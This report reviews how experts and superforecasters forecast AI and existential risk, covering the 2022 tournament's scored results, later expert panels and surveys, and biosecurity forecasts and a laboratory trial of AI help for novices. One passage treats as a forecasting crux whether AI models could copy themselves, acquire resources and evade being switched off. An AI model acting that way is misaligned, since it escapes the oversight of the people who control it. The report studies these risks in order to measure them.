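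## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its accuracy three years later

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, asked 169 people how likely it was that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers would devastate humanity by 2100. They also made forecasts about the next few years, on matters ranging from AI test scores to the price of hydrogen. Some of the short-range questions now have answers, so anyone can compare how accurate specialists and superforecasters were over about three years and use that as a proxy for the reliability of their long-range forecasts.

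### Who took part and what they did

Eighty of the participants were experts and 89 were superforecasters. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a forecasting company, and had earned the title by accurately forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The institute recruited experts by advertising and by contacting research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers in companies and universities to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

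Recruiting this way risks a selection effect. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 44 percent had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, against 11 percent of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The reader suspects that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project are also unusually open to odd ideas. Even if that is wrong, the expert medians can't represent AI researchers in general.

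Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field grouped together, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, each merged team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they produced more than five million words.

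All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe ran to three pages. These detailed definitions avoid the vagueness of the main question in the AI Impacts surveys.

Participants typically put in dozens of hours, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute's incentives included cash prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to award prizes, so it also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what the others would forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes a similar method,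 reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. If careful people tend to reach similar answers, someone who can predict those answers is probably careful too, but the method can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

### The estimates, and how little debate changed them

The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The medians were 12 and 2 percent for a catastrophe, defined as AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

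On AI questions, "domain expert" meant a specialist in AI, as Karger says, and the institute's report lists experts from other fields separately. The 80 experts included 14 specialists in biological risk, about ten in nuclear risk, and some generalists, so probably no more than about 55 were AI specialists. Some of the AI specialists worked at companies and others at universities, so their median reflects research skill and knowledge of the risk arguments more than inside access. Later panels by the same institute asked AI company staff separately. Two other figures from the tournament, 6 and 1 percent, are for extinction from any cause, although Karger gives them as figures for AI at one point in the interview.

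Karger doubts that experts are simply worse than superforecasters at handling tiny probabilities, because the two groups gave virtually identical estimates, about 0.004 percent, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. People have a long record of past events to work from when estimating those risks. The agreement is good evidence that experts don't inflate every small number. It is weaker evidence against a selection effect, since people don't choose to study AI because they fear asteroids.

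Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to attribute the specialists' worry to technical familiarity, because knowing how neural networks work can't explain why someone is more afraid of nuclear war. A general view of how well societies cope with dangerous technology could explain both fears.

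The groups disagreed less about AI's future capabilities than about their effects. AI specialists expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. They expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. But the specialists gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. The superforecasters expected regulation and gradual adoption to slow the technology's effects, a judgement more about institutions than about machine learning.

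Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where no result would prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

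The format may be partly to blame. Several participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recall slow written exchanges among mostly anonymous users. One says feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Still, four months gave the specialists a fair chance to present any evidence that would convince competent outsiders, except private company data, which employees could not have shared.

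Some of the gap could also come from how the institute asked for numbers. Its experiment with rare events and "1 in X" answers drastically cut extinction estimates, but it used members of the public. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants because the experts had mostly settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large.

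### Which forecasts came true

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

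The groups were equally accurate overall, but their relative accuracy differed by subject. The table shows probabilities for the AI questions and median forecasts for the two climate technology questions.

| Question | What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | Scores well above expectations | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | Scores well above expectations | 25% | 7.2% |
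| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Scores well above expectations | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes |

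On average, the domain experts assigned a probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7 percent. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, which looks like a shared bias towards expecting slow progress, with the superforecasters more biased than the experts. A low probability on one question would not by itself show bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see results beyond her 90th percentile one time in ten.

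These results are some reason to trust the AI specialists more, but a thin basis for preferring them on every question about AI. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event fixed in advance, the specialists gave the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models after 2022 lies behind all four, so they are far from independent. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but if that improvement counts as one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

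The climate results suggest another reason for caution. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI specialists may have understood scaling, the tendency of models to improve with more computing power and data. Or they may have been enthusiastic about their own field, as experts commonly are, and AI happened to progress quickly. Four test results are too few to show which explanation is right. A fairer test would include AI milestones that specialists expected but that weren't reached.

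Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical individual in either group. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" is right until a catastrophe occurs, so its success is weak evidence about rare disasters. The result does show that, on these questions, typical individuals added no accuracy beyond simple extrapolation.

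The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, an improvement more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat extrapolating the trend. Pooling works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it can't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction. On the four AI questions, a simple average of the superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts would have given about 17 percent to what happened, more than the superforecasters gave and less than the specialists did.

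### Accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against claims that good forecasters tend to dismiss AI risk or tend to take it seriously. It is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill is unrelated to estimates of AI risk. A score over a few dozen questions is partly luck, and many participants answered only some of them. Suppose that true skill correlated at 0.3 with low estimates of AI risk, but that only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill. The scores would then correlate with the estimates at 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which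 is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from chance with 169 people.

Another problem is that the questions covered several subjects, so someone could score well by being right about hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons while being wrong about AI. A closer test would compare beliefs about AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone, but so few of the 38 questions concerned AI that the result would depend mostly on luck.

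More AI questions might not help much if people who are worried about AI and people who aren't make similar short-range forecasts, as Karger and colleagues' result on strong believers in AI risk suggests. If the two groups agree about 2025, that year's outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. The questions that resolve in 2030 may distinguish them better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9 percent.

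### Searching for the questions that divide them

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to find out why. All the members of the "concerned" group were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to Matthews (2024), writing for Vox, the outcome they had to forecast included both human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse", such as one that kept the population below one million for a million years or more. The concerned group initially put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, this 250-fold gap does not show how far apart experts and forecasters usually are.

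Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger says they came to understand each other's arguments well. The two groups' estimates in the published summary were 20 and 0.12 percent, so the gap had narrowed only a little. Karger sees no sign that a thousand hours would have produced agreement. Rosenberg (2025) describes the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

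The institute had hoped that the dispute came from different expectations for the next few years, so it looked for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. The value of a crux depends on how far an answer would move someone and how likely that person thinks the answer is. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they thought a "yes" only about 1 percent likely. The expected increase from a "yes" was therefore 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009 of a percentage point. Even the best crux was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

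Another crux for the concerned group was whether major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year, a question that has little to do with machine learning. Such a war would have changed their estimate substantially, perhaps because they expected it to speed up investment in AI. To find more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and drew 75 more from them.

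The sceptical and concerned groups of 2023 made similar long-term forecasts. The sceptics gave AI a 90 percent chance of outperforming people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88 percent. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Karger concludes that much of the groups' disagreement is about when the danger will come.

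The sceptics' two figures are odd together. If the 30 percent risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.3 percent, far more than the 0.1 percent they gave. They must expect most of the danger to come later, or be counting many outcomes less severe than the catastrophe in the first question. Karger also thinks the dispute stems partly from deeper differences over how fragile the world is. Nothing in the project suggests that one side simply misunderstood the technology, although the two sides may have pictured quite different machines when they agreed that powerful AI was coming.

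### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI risk?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' views on AI risk should have little influence on anyone. They see only a few good reasons to defer to someone. That person may have a visible track record in exactly the domain at issue, or belong to a field such as mathematics, where wrong beliefs are easily exposed and people who hold them don't last. Their arguments may repeatedly prove sound when checked, or they may be honest and much smarter than the person deferring.

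Critics argue that superforecasters fail on each count. Their record comes from elections, prices and wars, and on AI they have repeatedly underestimated progress. Their selection doesn't filter out mistaken views about AI in the way that proof filters out mistaken mathematics. The critics also report that, in conversation, superforecasters often know little about the technology. They tend to rely on the observation that no new invention has ever caused human extinction, which is a poor guide if advanced AI is more like a new intelligent species than a new invention. And good forecasters, though clever, are not so much cleverer than AI researchers that one should trust them without an argument.

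The tournament supports the complaint about the superforecasters' record, at least for test scores. The general literature also gives it some support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, says that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds it unclear whether general forecasters outperform experts in a well-defined field, and cites a shortage of data. The claim about what superforecasters know is weaker, because it rests on the critics' own conversations. It also depends on the critics' judgement of which arguments are sound, which is part of what the superforecasters dispute.

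AI specialists have no record of forecasting catastrophe either. Their profession selects for skill at building systems that work, which doesn't test their beliefs about extinction. *AIA Forecaster* also notes that even subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. The risk depends partly on regulation, rivalry between states and the pace of adoption. Nobody has a proven record on all of these, though some are close to the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation.

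Forecasting when a model will pass a test is closer to an AI specialist's daily work than forecasting how a government will respond to an AI disaster. The tournament gives policymakers some reason to lean towards specialists on test results, but hardly any reason to prefer either group on government responses. Estimating the risk of extinction requires both kinds of forecast.

A rough calculation shows how much the superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress could affect their estimate of extinction risk. They expected advanced AI by about 2060, which leaves 40 years before 2100 in which it could cause extinction. If it came in 2035 instead, there would be 65 years. With the same small risk in each year, their estimate would rise from 0.38 to about 0.6 percent, still only a fifth of the specialists' 3 percent. The correction would be larger if faster progress also made each year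 more dangerous by leaving less time to develop safeguards, but the two groups disagree about whether it does.

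## AI company staff compared with other experts, 2025–2026

The 2022 tournament did not separate company staff from other AI specialists, but the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does. Since June 2025, the institute has regularly asked the same people to forecast AI's abilities, use and effects. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Comparing the groups' forecasts shows whether they agree, but this is only indirect evidence of whether company staff know better.

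*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three survey rounds. The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and from industry it wanted "key technical staff at frontier AI companies". Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. They mostly agreed with the superforecasters, but where the two groups differed, the experts usually expected faster change. For example, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, compared with 8 percent for the median superforecaster.

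Murphy and colleagues conclude that there are no systematic differences between the professions, contrary to the common belief that economists doubt AI progress and company staff are unusually optimistic about it. The institute compared every pair of professions on each forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess is not strong evidence of a real difference, because the same people answered all the questions, so the comparisons are not independent.

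### What the comparison could have missed

Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If these 20 expected faster progress than everyone else by 0.6 standard deviations, and the other 56 held the same views as the computer scientists, the industry group's average would be only 0.6 × 20/76 = 0.16 standard deviations higher than the computer scientists' average. With 76 people in each group, a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it would usually miss one of 0.16.

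The result is therefore good evidence that AI industry staff as a whole do not differ greatly in their views from other experts, but weak evidence about insiders at frontier companies. Comparing those 20 people directly with the other 319 would be more informative. On a single question, this comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, but a smaller gap might still be detectable if it pointed the same way on dozens of questions.

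The institute planned to compare the professions' accuracy as questions came due. Its reports on two rounds from spring 2026 treat the experts as a single group and give no accuracy scores by profession.

### Company leaders and the disputed scenario question

According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of frontier companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, and most of the panel expected it later. The median expert thought that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with the 6.8 percent implied by past trends. This is a much milder outcome than the unemployment of 10 to 20 percent that Amodei had said was possible within five years.

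If technical staff shared their leaders' expectations, the industry group should have leaned at least slightly towards faster progress, and it didn't. Inside access doesn't explain a gap between leaders and staff well, because senior researchers see much of the same evidence. A selection effect could explain it, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to found a company to build it. Leaders also have to raise money, and bold forecasts help them do that. But the panel had so few members from frontier companies that leaders and staff at those companies may not actually differ.

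The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. To illustrate the contrast, the institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance, a figure it later had to correct.

Critics objected that respondents only had to consider which scenario would match reality best, so an answer of "rapid" did not mean that they expected everything in the description to come true. Their more serious objection was that the survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than asking for a probability. Someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23, while giving "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. Someone who expected a unanimous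 vote, with a 23 percent chance that it would be for "rapid", might give the same answer.

In November 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. This figure isn't the probability of that scenario, so it can't be compared directly with a company leader's prediction. The forecast for white-collar jobs doesn't have this problem.

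### Five groups forecast the American economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did ask for probabilities. It surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Participants still chose the best match among three scenarios, so the first objection to the panel's question applies here too.

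The main results combine the 27 company staff with the 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so they don't show the views of company staff separately. In the table, the range for rapid progress covers the middle half of each group's answers, and the other figures are medians.

| Forecast | Economists (69) | AI experts (52) | Superforecasters (38) | Public (401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 7–20% | 5–20% | 5–15% | 5–25% |
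| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Every group considered rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios. On average, economists gave it a 14.0 percent chance, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. The AI experts' answers overlapped almost completely with the economists'.

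The AI experts and economists differed widely only when they had to assume rapid progress and look about twenty years ahead. In that scenario, the AI experts forecast economic growth of 5.3 percent a year, enough to double the economy in about 13 years. The economists forecast 3.5 percent, which would take 20 years. The AI experts also expected workers to do worse, with 8 percent unemployment in 2050 compared with the economists' 6 percent, and workers receiving 40 percent of national output instead of 45 percent. These forecasts depend mostly on how firms, workers and governments respond to AI, and engineers have no obvious advantage over economists in predicting that.

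### Disagreement within the groups

Karger and colleagues found that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group, so knowing someone's profession is little help in guessing their forecast. The middle half of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability between 16.5 and 60 percent, a spread of more than 43 points. The average economist (38.6 percent) and the average superforecaster (45.0 percent) were about six points apart.

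Weighting by profession would therefore often change very little. The average of the economists' and AI experts' medians for growth in 2045–2049 is 2.75 percent, and counting the AI experts three times as heavily raises it to about 2.9 percent. If progress is rapid, the same change in weights raises the average more noticeably, from 4.4 to about 4.9 percent, but the AI experts' case for extra weight is weakest on that question.

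Profession matters little for opinion but could still matter for accuracy. Giving more weight to the most accurate people in each group might help a great deal if they could be identified in advance, but job titles would be a poor way to identify them.

Karger and colleagues found that about 84 percent of the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent came from disagreement about what would happen to growth in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario was likely, which is the kind technical knowledge might settle. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

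Each scenario combined progress in research, coding and robotics, so two economists who appeared to disagree about economics may have been imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because economists who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress on mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. If they are right, even perfect information about the next generation of AI would not resolve most of the economists' disagreement about growth. Their survey did not cover whether the same is true of disagreement about catastrophe.

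### Do the staff who take part represent their companies?

Karger and colleagues sought company staff at organisations whose models used the most computing power or ranked highest on a public leaderboard, and at AI companies that had each raised at least $500 million. They picked research and engineering staff at random within each company and sent 2,209 invitations, some of them duplicates. Thirty people completed the survey, or about 1.4 percent of the invitations. The completion rate was higher among AI policy researchers, with 27 completed surveys from 594 invitations (4.5 percent).

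The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which may not attract busy engineers at frontier companies. With so few replies, even a modest difference in willingness to reply could reverse the apparent balance of opinion. Suppose 60 percent of staff expect rapid progress, but only 1 percent of them reply, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The overall response rate would be 1.4 percent, as it was here, and only 43 percent of respondents would expect rapid progress.

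People who are excited about AI, or frightened by it, might be more willing than others to spend a day forecasting its effects, but nobody knows whether the results are biased in this way. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results to match the experience and location of those invited. The other groups were too small for this, and they caution that those groups' results describe only the people who took part.

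Confidentiality is another problem, because both projects asked participants to explain their forecasts and an employee can't cite an unreleased model. She could still let it affect her forecast, and the survey would then capture some of her inside knowledge without the evidence behind it. Or, to be safe, she might use only public information or not take part. A company could find out how representative the volunteers are by surveying all its research staff anonymously with the panel's questions and publishing the results.

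### The panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaced. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median date was 2047.

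The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given the 20 percent chance that it does not, the conditional probability must reach 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8) for the overall probability to reach 50 percent. The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is even further from the company leaders' dates than 2050 is.

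The panel raised its forecast of AI's impact on society. Participants used forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which a level-7 technology, such as credit cards, is the most important of its decade and a level-8 technology, such as electricity, is the most important of its century. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's level by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel had no earlier AGI date to revise because the institute had not asked for one in the first round.

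The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved their gap with the experts. This is only mild evidence that the experts had understood something earlier, because both groups moved in response to the same year of news and AI's impact in 2040 is still unknown. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer.

A new result nearly reached another forecast while the survey was still open. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When the round opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase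 that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The forecast wasn't yet wrong, but with more than seven months left it looked too low. Anthropic staff who had used Mythos before METR published its result could have known this earlier than other participants.

Superforecasters thought an AI system would probably manage longer, eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, while experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists had expected faster progress on tests than superforecasters did. The panel's experts differ from those specialists because they include economists and policy researchers, but superforecasters evidently don't always expect slower progress.

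From 19 May to 10 June, the panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Many participants explained that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

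Inside access could therefore matter indirectly, by showing which of these scenarios is more likely. An expert who gave the two even odds would put the risk at 6 percent. If she learned for certain which one to expect, her estimate would rise to 10 percent for rapid progress or fall to 2 percent for slow progress. These changes are substantial, but a fivefold difference can't account for the 250-fold gap between the institute's concerned and sceptical groups of 2023.

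### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

The panel's long-range forecasts will take years to resolve, but a survey by the website AI Digest covered only 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 participants chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in AI Digest's newsletter. About 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

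This group's median forecasts for tests of AI ability were mostly close, and the larger misses were more often too low than too high, although sceptics might expect such people to exaggerate AI progress.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
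| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, and the average of 81 percent shows good calibration. The share fell to 58 percent on revenue, where forecasts were too low and too confident. Participants predicted test scores better than revenue, but one year and seven questions are too little evidence for a general rule.

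Epoch AI's review did not compare forecasters by job or years of experience, so it can't show whether company staff predict better than hobbyists. It did compare people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group predicted the next year's test scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). The 2022 tournament also found no clear link between short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs.

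New information made a clearer difference to forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards. OpenAI staff who had already seen o3's score would have had an advantage until the announcement.

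The score came from OpenAI's internal testing. When Epoch AI ran its own tests of o3, the highest score was closer to 19 percent. Anyone inside or outside OpenAI who relied on the company's figure was using a number that an independent test did not reproduce.

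## Predictions about AI and biological weapons

Company staff and other experts made similar forecasts about AI in general. Biological weapons are a harder case, because few people know both AI systems and laboratory biology well. Nobody can yet score forecasts of an epidemic that AI helped cause, so researchers have scored forecasts of two proxies: when AI would match virologists on a written test, and how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. Biologists and superforecasters underestimated AI's performance on the test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

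### What biologists expected of AI

For its July 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled general forecasters, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Some of the experts ran university laboratories and others worked on biosecurity at think tanks. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. The institute then asked participants to suppose that AI had gained various capabilities. If AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

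The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

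The numbers are rough, and two of them are hard to reconcile. The experts gave a lower figure for a world in which half the population can make influenza virus with AI's help than for one in which AI has done well on a test, although the first sounds more dangerous. They may have found each scenario generally alarming and multiplied their baseline by four or five.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

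That mistake had a large effect on the risk estimate. An expert's overall figure should equal

P(epidemic, given a pass) × P(pass) + P(epidemic, given no pass) × P(no pass),

where a "pass" means that AI matches the top virologists by early 2026. Suppose an expert whose overall figure is 0.3 percent gives a pass a 5 percent chance. With 1.5 percent for the first term's risk, she must put the risk without a pass at about 0.24 percent. If a colleague who followed AI closely had persuaded her that a pass was 95 percent likely, her overall figure would have risen to about 1.4 percent, although she had learned nothing new about biology.

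This is a good argument for asking people with technical familiarity what AI can do. It is weaker evidence for trusting insiders in particular, because the study had no group of AI developers to compare with the biologists on forecasting.

### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the test to a newer model, reports that it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Virology experts scored 21.1 percent on the text-only questions. A researcher on the later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

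Experts score so low on the test that a model could beat most of them and still get most of its answers wrong. A virologist would catch many of those errors, but a beginner might act on them and lose a week before discovering the mistake. The Beam report acknowledges that the test measures only knowledge, and someone who knows the answer may still be unable to carry out the work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

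*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI's knowledge helped people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

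Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with low-risk materials in an equipped laboratory, where staff taught them safety but not technique. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the team registered success at all three core tasks as its main measure.

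Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is one person, so it doesn't suggest that AI hindered participants. With so few successes, the trial also could not rule out a sizeable benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

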